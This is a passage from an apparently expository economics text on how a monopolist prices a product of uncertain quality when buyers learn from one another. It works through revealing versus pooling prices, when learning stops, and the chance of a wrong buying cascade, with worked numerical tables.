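| 0.300 | 0.500 | 42% | 0.210 | 0.155 |
| 0.500 | 0.700 | 50% | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| 0.700 | 0.845 | 58% | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 0.845 | 0.927 | 64% | 0.591 | 0.700 |

At either price, the seller fails to capture some of the product's expected value. At a belief of 0.5, half of all buyers have low signals and would pay up to 0.3. They don't buy at the revealing price, so the seller loses 0.15 on average. Everyone buys at the pooling price, but buyers with high signals pay 0.4 less than they would have, so she loses 0.2 on average. She therefore earns more today by revealing, and the information costs her nothing.

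As buyers grow more optimistic, a low signal makes less difference to what they will pay. The discount needed to sell to everyone shrinks, while turning buyers away becomes more expensive. The two profits are equal when αλ = λ⁻, which gives

λ = (α² + α − 1) / [α(2α − 1)].

For α = 0.7 this is 0.19/0.28, or about 0.679. Above that belief, revealing requires a sacrifice, which is only 0.01 at a belief of 0.7 but 0.109 at the next rung.

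### Why revealing always raises future profit

The sacrifice can be worthwhile because a seller who reveals the current buyer's signal always expects higher profits from later buyers than one who pools. Bose and colleagues prove this using the shape of the pooling price and the fact that the belief is a martingale.

1. If the seller charges the pooling price today, the belief stays at λ. She faces the same choice tomorrow, so if pooling is best today it remains best, and she earns λ⁻ in every later period.
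2. If she charges the revealing price, tomorrow's belief is either λ⁺ or λ⁻. At either one she could pool from then on, even if something else would earn more. The profit from doing so is therefore a lower bound on what she can expect.
3. The pooling price is a strictly convex function of the belief, and the two possible beliefs average out to λ. The average of the two possible pooling prices tomorrow is therefore higher than the pooling price at λ.

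Revealing one signal and then pooling forever therefore earns more from tomorrow onwards than pooling from the start. The best plan after revealing earns at least as much as this simple one.

At a belief of 0.5, today's pooling price is 0.3. Tomorrow's would be 0.5 after a sale and 0.155 after a refusal, or about 0.328 on average. At δ = 0.95, the later periods together count 19 times as much as today, so the extra 0.028 per period is worth about 0.52. The crude plan of experimenting once and then setting a price based on the result earns 0.35 today and about 6.22 later, or 6.57 altogether. Pooling from the start earns 6, and committing to a fixed price of 0.5 earns about 6.3.

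The pooling price can therefore be best only where it earns more today. At beliefs below 0.679, the revealing price earns more today and also provides information, so even a seller with no interest in the future would charge it. Above 0.679, she weighs a loss today against a gain later, and her choice depends on her discount factor. At a belief of 0.7, revealing costs her 0.01 today and raises the average pooling price from 0.5 to 0.532. At δ = 0.95, that increase is worth about 0.61, so she should clearly charge the revealing price.

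In the running example, a seller whose product keeps being refused never cuts the price to sell to everyone, even to stop buyers from becoming convinced that it is worthless. Bose and colleagues point out this surprising consequence in their 2001 version. At a low belief, the pooling price is so low that she has little profit left to protect, and she earns more from the few buyers who are still keen. If the product is bad, her price may drift down towards zero.

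### Where the extra profit comes from

Since the seller's reputation stays the same on average, her gain comes from the buyers. Buyers earn an informational rent, which is the surplus they keep because of what they privately know. At the pooling price and a belief of 0.5, this rent averages 0.2 per buyer. After one revealed signal it averages about 0.172, so the seller's gain of 0.028 per period equals the buyers' loss. A buyer's private signal is worth less as the public learns more, and the rent is zero once quality is certain.

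The average buyer never pays more than the product's expected value, which is 0.5 in the example. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the seller's revenue per buyer approaches this ceiling as δ approaches 1.

Ottaviani and Prat (2000), in *The Value of Public Information in Monopoly*, prove a more general version of this result. Their monopolist sells to one privately informed buyer and may offer a menu of quantities or qualities at different prices. Committing to make additional information public never lowers her expected profit, provided that the information is affiliated with the buyer's signal and the product's value. Affiliation means, roughly, that good news tends to come with other good news. The argument extends Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's 1982 linkage principle, which explains why an auctioneer gains from publishing what is known about the item for sale.

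An example by Ottaviani and Prat shows why the condition is needed. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 10, 11 or 12, and the buyer privately learns only whether it is worth 12. The seller does best to charge 10.5, the average of 10 and 11, which every buyer accepts. Suppose instead that a public announcement first reveals whether the value is 11. If it is, the seller can charge 11. If it isn't, the buyer knows whether the product is worth 10 or 12, and the seller does best to charge 10 and sell in either case. Her average revenue falls to about 10.33. The product's expected value is 11 whatever the announcement reveals, but the announcement makes the buyer's private signal more valuable. This can't happen in the herding model, because affiliation holds automatically when there are only two possible qualities.

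Public information can help buyers, since the seller may respond by changing whom she sells to. Suppose the seller in the running example had only one unit to sell. At a belief of 0.5 she would charge 0.7, and buyers would gain nothing. If a public high signal raised the belief to 0.7, she would earn slightly more by charging 0.5 and selling to everyone, and a buyer with a high signal would gain 0.345.

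### How precise signals must be

In the running example the first experiment costs nothing, but this depends on how good buyers' signals are. The clearest comparison is at beliefs close to zero, where the revealing price is about z² times the pooling price. (A high signal multiplies the odds by z and a low signal divides them by z.) The product is then almost certainly bad, so the buyer has a high signal with probability close to 1−α. Revealing earns more today if the higher price makes up for the lower chance of a sale:

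z² × (1−α) > 1, which simplifies to α² > 1−α.

The two sides of the simplified condition are equal at α = (√5−1)/2 ≈ 0.618. When beliefs are very low, the revealing price at α = 0.7 is about 5.4 times the pooling price and sells about 30% of the time, so it earns about 1.6 times as much. At α = 0.6, it is only 2.25 times the pooling price and sells about 40% of the time, so it earns 10% less.

Comparing the two prices' profits at beliefs near zero shows whether revealing ever earns more today. Both profits start at zero, but the profit from revealing is a straight line and the profit from pooling is a convex curve. If the curve starts out steeper than the line, it stays above the line at every belief above zero. If it starts out less steep, revealing earns more at first, but the curve crosses the line once, because at a belief of 1 pooling earns 1 and revealing earns only α.

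Below the threshold, every experiment costs the seller some of today's revenue. At α = 0.6 and a belief of 0.5, the revealing price earns 0.30 today and the pooling price earns 0.40. One revealed signal would raise the average pooling price in later periods only from 0.400 to about 0.404. At δ = 0.95 that increase is worth about 0.07, less than the 0.10 the seller gives up. At δ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.38, so the experiment is worthwhile. Noisy signals therefore discourage experiments both by raising their cost and by reducing how much they reveal.

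The figure of 0.618 applies only when the cost of production equals the product's low value. Bose and colleagues argue that this case is less artificial than it sounds, since a patent holder can often issue another licence at no cost and the patent may turn out to be worthless. If the cost is lower than the low value, a refusal also loses the seller a guaranteed profit, so selling to everyone is best when buyers are sufficiently pessimistic, however precise their signals are. If the cost is higher than the low value, selling to everyone at a low belief means selling at a loss. The revealing price then costs the seller less, even if signals are poor, although the seller may prefer to leave the market.

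### Why prices fall on average

A seller who charges the revealing price starts high and risks a long wait for her first sale. Bose and colleagues compare her to a worker who risks unemployment by asking for high wages early on, because later employers will see the work history. Her price rises after each sale and falls after each refusal. Bose and colleagues prove that the price is a supermartingale, which means that its expected value next period is at most its current value.

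Prices fall on average while the seller is still experimenting. The revealing price is a concave function of the belief, so good news raises the price by less than equally likely bad news lowers it. At a belief of 0.5, for example, the revealing price is 0.7. It rises to 0.845 after a sale or falls to 0.5 after a refusal, each with probability one half, so the next price averages about 0.672.

Prices also fall when the seller stops experimenting and sells to everyone. Suppose she does so when the belief reaches 0.845. The last buyer paid 0.845, but the next one pays the pooling price of 0.7. Ottaviani describes this as cutting the price of an expensive good once it becomes popular. The price cut follows good news, although an outsider who saw only the prices might take it for a sign of weak demand. (If the seller instead leaves the market, she has no meaningful price. Bose and colleagues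 assume that she posts one just above the revealing price, so that leaving doesn't disturb the result.)

The prediction holds for good and bad products taken together. In the example above, the average price in the second period is about 0.741 if the product is good and 0.603 if it is bad. A researcher who collected data only on products that later succeeded could therefore find rising early prices even if the model were right.

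I would be a mistake to treat falling prices as strong evidence for the model in any case.

Kyle Bagwell and Michael Riordan's 1991 model also has high prices that decline, but for a different reason. Their seller knows her product is good and charges a high price to prove it, which becomes less necessary as more buyers become informed. The declining prices in Bose and colleagues' model also depend on there being only two signals. They constructed an example with three signals in which prices rise on average during the learning phase, and they report other cases in which the price rises when the seller begins selling to everyone.

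### Private and social value

The seller values information for the profit it brings her, but its value to society depends on whether it improves decisions about who should have the product. Prices only move money between buyers and the seller, so society's gain from each unit sold is the unit's value minus the cost of producing it.

In the running example, the product costs nothing to make and is never worth less than zero, so there is no reason to turn anyone away. At a belief of 0.5, selling to everyone creates an expected value of 0.5 per period. The revealing price creates only 0.35, because buyers with low signals don't buy. The loss of 0.15 has no social benefit, since selling to everyone would still be the right policy whatever the signal turned out to be.

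The seller may even give up profit for information that has no social use. Suppose the product is worth either 0.5 or 1.5 and still costs nothing to make. At a belief of 0.5, the pooling price is 0.8 and always sells, while the revealing price is 1.2 and sells half the time, for an expected profit of 0.6. The revealing price lowers her profit by 0.2 today, but it raises later pooling prices by 0.028 on average, as before. That increase is worth about 0.52 at δ = 0.95, so she chooses the revealing price. Society loses 0.4, because half of all buyers go without a product that they value at 0.8. A patient monopolist in this position experiments too much, unlike the self-interested buyers in the fixed-price model, who experimented too little.

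When the cost lies between the product's low and high values, information is useful to society because bad products should not be made. Suppose the product is worth 1 or 0 and costs 0.5, as in the earlier adoption problem. At a belief of 0.5, the revealing price of 0.7 earns 0.2 on each sale, or an average of 0.1 per buyer, while the pooling price of 0.3 would lose 0.2 on each sale. A buyer with a low signal values the product at less than it costs to make, so it is now efficient not to sell to that buyer.

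The higher cost also gives the seller more reason to keep revealing signals as the belief rises. At a belief of 0.845, the seller earns about 0.27 today by revealing signals and 0.20 by selling to everyone. So even a seller who cared nothing about the future would wait until the belief reached 0.927, three net sales above the starting point, before selling to everyone. At a fixed price of 0.5, one purchase was enough to start a buying cascade. Ottaviani finds that expected long-run inefficiency is generally lower when a monopolist adjusts the price than when the price is fixed.

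Bad news is more of a problem, because the seller may give up. After one refusal, the belief is 0.3 and the revealing price is 0.5, which just covers her cost. A seller who cares about the future stays in the market, since she loses nothing by waiting for a sale that would restore the belief to 0.5. After a second refusal, the revealing price is 0.3, and she would lose 0.2 on each sale. She might accept these losses for a while, hoping that a run of sales will raise the price above her cost. But if the belief falls far enough, the chance of recovery no longer justifies the losses, and she leaves even though the product may be good.

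She can justify these losses only because she will be the one to profit if the product's reputation recovers. Moscarini and Ottaviani (1995), in *Economic Models of Social Learning*, compare her with an industry in which many firms sell the same product. If one firm paid for an experiment and buyers then thought better of the product, its competitors would benefit just as much, and competition would push the price down to cost. The firm could not recover what it had spent, so no firm would pay for the experiment.

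## How patience moves the point at which learning stops

Once a product has a good enough reputation, charging the revealing price costs the seller some profit today and gains her a little in every later period. The more patient she is, the more those later periods count. Bose and colleagues prove two results about where the balance falls:

- Take any public belief strictly between 0 and 1. If the seller is patient enough, she does not pool at that belief. She either charges the revealing price or leaves the market.
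- Take any discount factor below 1. The seller pools at every belief that is close enough to 1.

These results are compatible because they hold different variables fixed. The discount factor needed to keep a seller experimenting rises towards 1 as the belief does. For example, a discount factor of 0.95 can be high enough at a belief of 0.9 but too low at 0.99. A more patient seller stops experimenting at a higher belief, but for any discount factor below 1, there is still a range of beliefs above that point where she would pool.

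Neither result depends on buyers having only two possible signals. Bose and colleagues note that both also follow from their more general 2006 paper.

### A loss that stays and a gain that shrinks

For the product that is worth 1 or 0 and costs nothing to make, revealing lowers the seller's profit today by λ⁻ − αλ, the pooling price minus the expected profit from the revealing price. When buyers are almost sure that the product is good, both prices are close to 1, but buyers with a low signal still refuse the revealing price. The loss therefore tends to 1 − α, which is 0.3 in the running example.

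The possible gain from revealing shrinks near certainty. No pricing policy can earn more than λ per period on average, because buyers never pay more on average than the product's expected value, and the expected belief stays at λ. Pooling already earns λ⁻ per period, so information can add at most λ − λ⁻ in each later period, and this gap closes as λ approaches 1. For a given discount factor δ, the later periods together count δ/(1−δ) times as much as today. This weight is finite, even if large, so the discounted gain falls below 0.3 when λ is close enough to 1.

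If the discount factor δ rises while the belief stays fixed, today's loss does not change. Because the pooling price is a convex function of the belief, revealing one signal raises the average pooling price by some positive amount, however small. The weight on that amount, δ/(1−δ), grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss.

### Two tests for the running example

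Two short calculations show roughly where a particular seller stops. The numbers below come from applying them to the running example, not from Bose and colleagues' paper.

The reveal-once test compares pooling forever with revealing one more signal and then pooling forever. Write λ⁻⁻ for the belief after two more low signals, and m, as before, for the probability that the next buyer has a high signal. Revealing once is better if

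αλ − λ⁻ + [δ/(1−δ)] × [mλ + (1−m)λ⁻⁻ − λ⁻] > 0.

At a belief of 0.845, revealing costs the seller 0.109 today. The next period's pooling price would be 0.845 after a sale, which has probability 0.638, or 0.5 after a refusal. The average is 0.720, so the gain is 0.020 in every later period. Revealing passes the test if δ/(1−δ) is more than about 5.4, which requires a discount factor above about 0.845 (the match with the belief is a coincidence). At δ = 0.95, the later gains are worth about 0.38, so the seller should continue.

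Passing this test is enough to justify revealing, but failing it doesn't settle the matter, because the seller might do better by revealing several more signals. The ceiling test works in the other direction. It assumes that after revealing one signal she will earn the most that anyone could, which is λ per period on average. Revealing cannot pay unless

αλ + δλ/(1−δ) > λ⁻/(1−δ), or equivalently δ > (λ⁻/λ − α)/(1−α).

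At a belief of 0.994, the right-hand side is about 0.973. A seller with δ = 0.95 who reveals would earn 0.696 today and at most 18.88 later, for a total of at most 19.58. Pooling forever earns 19.71, so she should stop. Bose and colleagues use the same ceiling on later earnings in one of their proofs.

The tests leave the beliefs 0.927, 0.967 and 0.986 undecided for this seller. One can settle them using Bose and colleagues' result that the best policy in this case is to reveal below some stopping belief and pool from there on, which leaves only the number of net sales (sales minus refusals) to choose. The table gives the exact discount factor above which revealing is best at each belief, alongside the results of the two tests.

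| Net sales | Public belief | Loss today from revealing | Ceiling test: revealing cannot pay below δ = | Revealing is best above δ = | Reveal-once test: revealing surely pays above δ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.109 | 0.429 | 0.750 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.196 | 0.704 | 0.908 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.250 | 0.861 | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.277 | 0.938 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
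| 6 | 0.994 | 0.290 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.9997 |

A seller with δ = 0.95 reveals at 0.927 and pools at 0.967, so her stopping belief is 0.967. With δ = 0.5 it would be 0.845, and with δ = 0.99 it would be 0.994.

At a belief of 0.927, the seller reveals even though the reveal-once test fails. The test assumes that she would pool after a refusal, which lowers the belief to 0.845. But she would keep revealing at that belief, and her expected profit from then on is 15.3 instead of 14. A refusal therefore hurts her less than the test assumes, which is enough to make revealing the better choice.

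Higher up the table, a seller waits for one more net sale only if its effective horizon, 1/(1−δ), is about 2.4 times as long. This factor approaches the signal strength, 7/3, as the belief approaches 1, so the gap between the stopping belief and 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − δ.

Stopping at some point matters more than choosing the exact point. Starting from a belief of one half, a seller with δ = 0.95 expects to earn a total of 8.63 if she stops learning after four net sales, 8.50 if she stops after three, and 8.58 if she stops after five. If she never stops, she expects to earn only 7. A seller who always charges the revealing price earns αλ per period on average, which is 70% of the product's expected value however patient she is. Learning raises her earnings because she eventually uses what she learns to sell to everyone at a high price.

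### When the cost equals the low value

So far, the cost of production and the product's low value have both been zero. Bose and colleagues also solve the cases where the cost is below or above the low value. The seller pools at very high beliefs in all these cases, but her choice at very low beliefs depends on the cost and sometimes on the signal precision.

| Cost of production | At very low beliefs | Is a cascade certain? | As δ approaches 1 |
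|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the low value, α above 0.618 | Reveals | Only if the product is good | The stopping belief tends to 1 |
| Equal to the low value, α below 0.618 | Pools | Yes | The lower stopping belief tends to 0 and the upper one to 1 |
| Below the low value | Pools | Yes | The lower stopping belief tends to 0 and the upper one to 1 |
| Above the low value | Leaves the market | Yes | The belief at which she sells to everyone tends to 1 |

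In the running example, a good product is certain to reach four net sales eventually, and then everyone buys. A bad product has a 3.4% chance of ever doing so. If it doesn't, the seller keeps charging the revealing price as it drifts towards zero, and buyers gradually learn that the product is bad. Ottaviani concludes that a monopolist eventually stops learning, either by leaving or by capturing the entire market, but this example is an exception because learning may never stop.

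With noisier signals, the seller pools at very low beliefs, however patient she is. At these beliefs, pooling earns more today than revealing. Always revealing and always pooling each earn their expected profit today times 1/(1−δ), so patience doesn't change which is better. A long run of sales would let her charge everyone a high price, but from a low enough belief this is so unlikely, and so far off, that it adds almost nothing.

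There may also be no belief at which the seller reveals. At α = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, she pools at every belief, so buyers' decisions never reveal anything. If δ rises to 0.96, she reveals at some beliefs, including 0.3. When the precision is exactly at the threshold of about 0.618, the formulas of Bose and colleagues imply that she pools at every belief for discount factors up to about 0.81. If her discount factor is higher, she reveals at all beliefs below a single stopping point, as she does with precise signals.

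In the 2001 version of their paper, Bose and colleagues say that a patient seller triggers herding only when the true state is known with high probability. The seller may need to be very patient for this to hold. For example, with signals of precision 0.6, a seller with an effective horizon of 20 periods triggers herding immediately, even if buyers think the product is equally likely to be good or bad.

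### When the cost is below the low value

If even a bad product is worth more than it costs to make, each refusal loses the seller a guaranteed profit. As the belief approaches zero, the loss from revealing tends to α times that profit and the possible gain tends to zero, just as when the belief approaches one. The belief eventually reaches one of the two stopping points, so a cascade of purchases is certain.

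Suppose again that the product is worth 0.5 or 1.5 and costs nothing to make, and that α = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the seller reveals at beliefs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.845, and pools at 0.155 and below and at 0.927 and above. Starting from a belief of 0.5, she cuts the price to 0.573 after two net refusals, or sets it at 1.345 after three net sales, and sells to everyone at either price. A good product gets stuck at the low price about 17% of the time, and a bad one reaches the high price about 6.5% of the time.

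These mistakes affect how much buyers pay, but not who gets the product, because everyone buys once learning has stopped. The seller's upper stopping belief is one step lower than in the running example because each lost sale now costs her more, so she is less willing to keep testing a product that buyers already like.

Patience widens the range of beliefs at which the seller reveals, in both directions. But Bose and colleagues prove that if signals are precise enough, she reveals at some middle beliefs whatever her discount factor. If α is 0.618 or less and she is impatient enough, she pools from the start.

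### When the cost is above the low value

If a bad product is worth less than it costs to make, the seller will leave the market after enough refusals. A cascade is certain here too, but it may be one in which nobody buys.

For the product that is worth 1 or 0 and costs 0.5 to make, with α = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the seller leaves when the belief falls to 0.033, which takes four net refusals from a belief of one half. She starts selling to everyone when it reaches 0.986, which takes five net sales from one half. At a belief of 0.073, she stays even though her revealing price is only 0.155 and she expects to lose 0.11 on the next buyer. She abandons about 3.3% of good products and ends up selling about 1.4% of bad ones to everyone.

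In the earlier adoption problem, a planner facing the same choices let a herd begin at a lead of four signals in either direction. The monopolist gives up at the same point but waits for one more net sale before selling to everyone. Selling to everyone creates the same total value in both cases, but the monopolist has to leave part of it to buyers with high signals. This makes it less attractive to her than to the planner, so she learns for slightly longer.

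Bose and colleagues' general result implies that a patient seller in this market reveals or exits at any given belief. If she is patient enough, exit at that belief can also be ruled out. Suppose she plans to charge the revealing price to a fixed number of buyers, then sell to everyone if they all buy and leave otherwise. If the number is large enough, a full run of sales raises the pooling price above cost. Her losses during the run are limited because she serves only that many buyers. The run has a positive probability, and the profit after it grows in proportion to 1/(1−δ), so this crude plan beats leaving when δ is close enough to 1. The belief at which she exits therefore tends to zero as she becomes more patient, but it is positive for every discount factor below 1.

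### Why learning can stop and then resume

In most of these examples, the seller reveals over one unbroken range of beliefs. A numerical illustration in Christophe Chamley's 2004 textbook suggests that this pattern is general when the cost is above the low value, with the seller exiting at low beliefs, learning at middle ones and selling to everyone at high ones. Bose and colleagues show that the range can also have a gap, where the seller pools at some middle belief but would reveal at both lower and higher ones.

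The gap requires noisy signals and a cost only slightly above the low value. If H is the high value, set 1 above the low value, and c is the cost, the gap can arise only if α < (1−α²)(H−c). With α = 0.6, the cost must exceed the low value by less than 0.0625. Even then, the gap appears only for some discount factors.

The proof starts from the case where cost and low value are equal and signals are noisy, so that the seller pools at both low and high beliefs and reveals in between. If the cost then rises very slightly, her profits hardly change at most beliefs, and neither does her best price. But when the belief is close to zero, the pooling price no longer covers the cost. She therefore leaves the market at the very lowest beliefs and charges the revealing price at those just above. The old low-belief pooling range now has a revealing range on each side.

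In one example, a product is worth either 1 or 0 and costs 0.001 to make. Beliefs start at one half and move one signal at a time. With α = 0.6 and δ = 0.955, solving the seller's problem gives the following policy.

| Public belief | The seller's best choice |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 or less | Leave the market |
| 0.0003 to 0.025 | Charge the revealing price |
| 0.038 to 0.081 | Sell to everyone |
| 0.116 to 0.4 | Charge the revealing price |
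| 0.5 or more | Sell to everyone |

A seller who starts at a belief of 0.4 can therefore stop learning after either good or bad news. One sale raises the belief to 0.5, and five net refusals lower it to 0.081. In both cases she sells to everyone from then on. After the refusals, most buyers think the product is bad, but they buy it because it is cheap.

The reveal-once test shows why learning is worthwhile at a belief of 0.229 but not at 0.055 or 0.5. Revealing one signal costs money today at all three beliefs, and the cost rises with the belief. The signal's value also rises at first, because a signal can move an uncertain belief further than a nearly settled one, but it rises at a different rate.

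| Public belief | Loss today | Discounted later gain from one signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.0038 | 0.0023 |
| 0.229 | 0.0273 | 0.0303 |
| 0.500 | 0.0995 | 0.0816 |

From 0.055 to 0.229, the gain grows about thirteenfold and the loss about sevenfold, so revealing becomes worthwhile. By 0.5, the loss again exceeds the gain.

The gap doesn't depend on the exit option. Bose and colleagues point out that a seller who could not leave would charge the revealing price at all the lowest beliefs, and the pooling range above them could still exist. The gap disappears when the seller is more patient: at δ = 0.96 in the example, she reveals at every belief from just above the exit point up to 0.5, and sells to everyone from 0.6. When she is slightly less patient, the upper revealing range disappears instead, and at δ = 0.95 she sells to everyone at all beliefs from 0.038 upwards. The example therefore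 depends on a narrow range of discount factors as well as a tiny cost. It disproves the simple pattern as a general rule, but gives little reason to expect such gaps to be common.

### Can enough patience prevent cascades altogether?

*Endogenous Quality in Social Learning* makes a stronger claim about patient sellers. In its main model, the price is fixed and the seller chooses the quality for each buyer, with high quality costing her more. In an extension, Lukyanov and colleagues also let her choose the price. They show that at every belief strictly between 0 and 1, there is a range of prices at which buyers follow their signals. Their Proposition 9 states that a seller whose discount factor is above some threshold less than 1 keeps the price in that range at every belief, and so avoids cascades.

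The proposition puts the quantifiers in the wrong order. It requires one discount factor that is high enough for all beliefs, while the results of Bose and colleagues allow the required discount factor to depend on the belief. According to the proof, pooling gains the seller at most a bounded amount today and lowers her future profit by a positive amount on "compact interior subsets", meaning ranges of beliefs that stay some distance from 0 and 1. The proof uses this to conclude that a patient seller avoids pooling at all beliefs. But the future loss can shrink to zero as the belief approaches 1, so there may be no single discount factor that works for every such range.

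The ceiling test shows that the claim fails near 1. Let v be the value of a high-quality product. If buyers follow their signals, the seller makes a sale with probability at most α, even if she pays for high quality. Today she can earn at most αv, and later she can earn at most v per period, so revealing is worth no more than

αv + δv/(1−δ).

As the belief approaches 1, the price at which everyone buys approaches v. The paper assumes that the belief does not change during a cascade, so the seller can charge every buyer almost v forever without paying for high quality. That is worth nearly v/(1−δ), which exceeds the limit above by (1−α)v. At α = 0.7, she would give up about 30% of one period's revenue for almost no future gain. This is true for every discount factor below 1.

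The proof has a further problem, which affects middle beliefs too. It measures the future loss from pooling by the difference between the seller's future profit after a purchase and after a refusal. That difference is how much she has at stake in the buyer's decision. The value of revealing the signal is instead the average of her future profits after the two decisions, minus her future profit if the belief doesn't move. In the running example, at a belief of 0.845 and δ = 0.95, the discounted difference is about 4.6, while the discounted average gain from moving the belief is only about 0.17. This gain still exceeds today's loss of 0.109, so revealing is right, but by a far smaller margin than the proof's measure implies.

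A weaker claim does hold for a seller who knows no more than her buyers, as in Bose and colleagues' model. For any range of beliefs that excludes 0 and 1, such as 0.01 to 0.99, a patient enough seller never sells to everyone while beliefs are in that range. A wider range requires more patience. Patience can therefore postpone a buying cascade until buyers are almost certain that the product is good, but in the running example a cascade always starts eventually if the product is good.

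Cascades can disappear for a reason unrelated to patience. *Quality at Stale Prices* (Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina, 2025) studies a firm that is either committed to high quality or free to choose it, and that can revise its price only at random moments. Customers differ in taste, so at any price some with low signals buy and some with high signals don't. A purchase is always slightly more likely after a high signal, and in the equilibrium the paper constructs, it remains informative at every belief short of certainty. The market eventually learns the firm's type at a fixed discount rate, because no price can make every customer act alike.

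## How many buyers it takes before learning stops

The seller stops experimenting once the public belief reaches 0.967, and the number of buyers this takes depends on their signals. While she charges the revealing price, each buyer's decision reveals one signal, which multiplies or divides the public odds by z. The log-odds therefore rise or fall by log z with each buyer. For a product of given quality, these steps are independent, so the log-odds follow a random walk. The number of steps above the start equals net sales (sales minus refusals), and learning stops when net sales first reach n. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial belief of one half, n is 4.

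Bose and colleagues show where the barriers are. The waiting times and probabilities below come from applying standard random-walk results to those barriers, not from their paper.

### The wait for a good product

If the product is good, each buyer has a high signal with probability α. Let τ be the average number of buyers the seller needs to gain one net sale. The first buyer may buy, in which case she has it. Otherwise she has fallen one step behind and needs two net sales, one to get back to where she was and one to get ahead. Each of these takes τ buyers on average, so

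τ = 1 + (1−α) × 2τ, which gives τ = 1/(2α−1).

Each net sale takes 1/(2α−1) buyers on average, so n net sales take n/(2α−1). At α = 0.7 each net sale takes 2.5 buyers, and the seller in the running example, who needs four, waits for 10 buyers on average. This calculation assumes that the waiting time τ is finite. *Random walks* (Žitković, 2019) confirms this by deriving the full distribution of τ.

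The number of buyers varies a lot around this average. About 24% of good products sell to all of their first four buyers, and learning stops there. Learning has stopped by the eighth buyer for 59% of good products, but it takes more than 20 buyers for about 8%.

Noisier signals slow the walk because each step is smaller and more steps go in the wrong direction. When the product is good, each buyer adds an average of (2α−1) × log z to the log-odds. That is about 0.34 at α = 0.7 and 0.08 at α = 0.6, so the same improvement in reputation takes roughly four times as many buyers.

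### How often a bad product succeeds

A bad product's reputation drifts down, but a lucky run of sales can still carry it to the barrier. Take any particular sequence of sales and refusals that first reaches n net sales. Each sale is z times as likely if the product is good, and each refusal is z times as likely if it is bad. The sequence contains n more sales than refusals, so it is zⁿ times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. This is true of every sequence that reaches the barrier, and a good product is certain to follow one of them eventually. A bad product therefore reaches the barrier with probability

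1/zⁿ = ((1−α)/α)ⁿ.

*Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) derives the same formula for a gambler playing against unfavourable odds. With n = 4, the formula gives (3/7)⁴, or about 3.4%. At a fixed price of 0.5, 38% of bad products ended in a buying cascade.

Bad products that succeed do so as quickly as good ones, after 10 buyers on average, because every sequence that ends in success is less likely for a bad product by the same factor. How quickly a product succeeds is therefore no evidence of its quality. A product that sold to its first four buyers is no more likely to be good than one that took 30 buyers to get four sales ahead.

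The seller has little reason to care exactly how many bad products succeed. Stopping after three net sales instead of four would cost her only about 1.5% of her expected profit, but it would more than double the share of bad products that succeed, to 7.9%. Once a bad product has succeeded, every later buyer pays 0.927 for something worthless.

*Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) also compares how likely the same history is in each of the two states. Its model has no seller, and people choose in turn between two actions, one of which is right in each state. When signals have a precision of 0.75 and the states are equally likely, people settle on the wrong action with probability 4/13 in one state and 1/13 in the other. These probabilities differ because indifferent people always choose the same action. If a monopolist with δ = 0.95 sold a costless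 product, worth 1 or 0, to buyers with signals of this precision, she would again wait for four net sales. Only 1 in 81 bad products would get that far, and buyers would never permanently reject a good one.

Other ways of adding information can reduce one error but increase the other. Cheredina and Lukyanov let people pay for a public test that can prove one state but not the other, with a bounty for anyone who finds proof. In their main example, this cuts the 4/13 error probability to zero but raises the other from 1/13, or 7.7%, to about 14%. The second error rises because someone with a favourable signal, whose action would have started a correct cascade, now runs the test instead. The test fails half the time even in the state it can prove. If the first person's test fails, the public belief falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and two unfavourable signals in a row are then enough to make everyone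 abandon the right action.

### Why patience adds so few buyers

A more patient seller sets only a slightly higher barrier. Near certainty, each net sale divides the remaining doubt, 1−λ, by about 7/3, so three extra net sales reduce it more than tenfold. The two tests from the previous section show how much doubt a patient seller leaves.

- According to the ceiling test, the most that information could add to profit in each later period shrinks in proportion to the doubt. The seller therefore stops at the latest when the doubt falls below some constant times 1−δ.
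- In the reveal-once test, the gain from one more signal shrinks with the square of the doubt, because the pooling price is almost a straight line near certainty. The seller therefore continues at least until the doubt falls below some constant times √(1−δ).

The required number of net sales is roughly log(1/doubt) / log z. Under either bound, the expected number of buyers grows only in proportion to log(1/(1−δ)), the logarithm of the seller's effective horizon.

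The exact stopping points in the previous section follow the first bound. To find how much of the seller's time learning takes up, let D be the value today of one unit of money that arrives when a good product makes its next net sale. By the same reasoning as for the average wait,

D = δ × [α + (1−α)D²].

The solution is Žitković's generating function for the waiting time, evaluated at δ. In the running example, D is about 0.892. A dollar received when learning stops is worth Dⁿ dollars today, so learning takes up a share 1−Dⁿ of a good product's discounted time.

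This also gives the seller's profit. Write λₙ for the belief after n net sales, starting from one half. If she always charged the revealing price, she would earn α/2 per period on average. Switching to the pooling price at λₙ raises her expected profit per period from αλₙ to λₙ₋₁. Taking good and bad products together, the discounted probability of reaching that point is Dⁿ/(2λₙ). Her average profit per period is therefore

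α/2 + (Dⁿ/2) × (λₙ₋₁/λₙ − α).

For a patient seller, the best n is approximately the smallest n for which zⁿ exceeds C/(1−δ), where C = (2α−1)³/[α(1−α)²]. At α = 0.7, C is very close to 1. The table gives the exact solutions, with profit as a share of the maximum possible under any pricing policy.

| Discount factor | Net sales needed | Average wait for a good product | Bad products that succeed | Share of discounted time a good product spends on learning | Profit as a share of the ceiling |
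|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 buyers | 18% | 86% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 10 buyers | 3.4% | 37% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 15 buyers | 0.6% | 14% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 9 | 22.5 buyers | 0.05% | 2.2% | 99% |
| 0.9999 | 11 | 27.5 buyers | 0.009% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Between the second row and the last, the effective horizon grows from 20 periods to 10,000, but the average wait less than triples. Learning therefore takes longer but takes up a much smaller part of the horizon. This is why a patient seller can be so careful. She gives up the chance to sell to everyone while a few more buyers arrive, and then charges a slightly higher price for a very long time.

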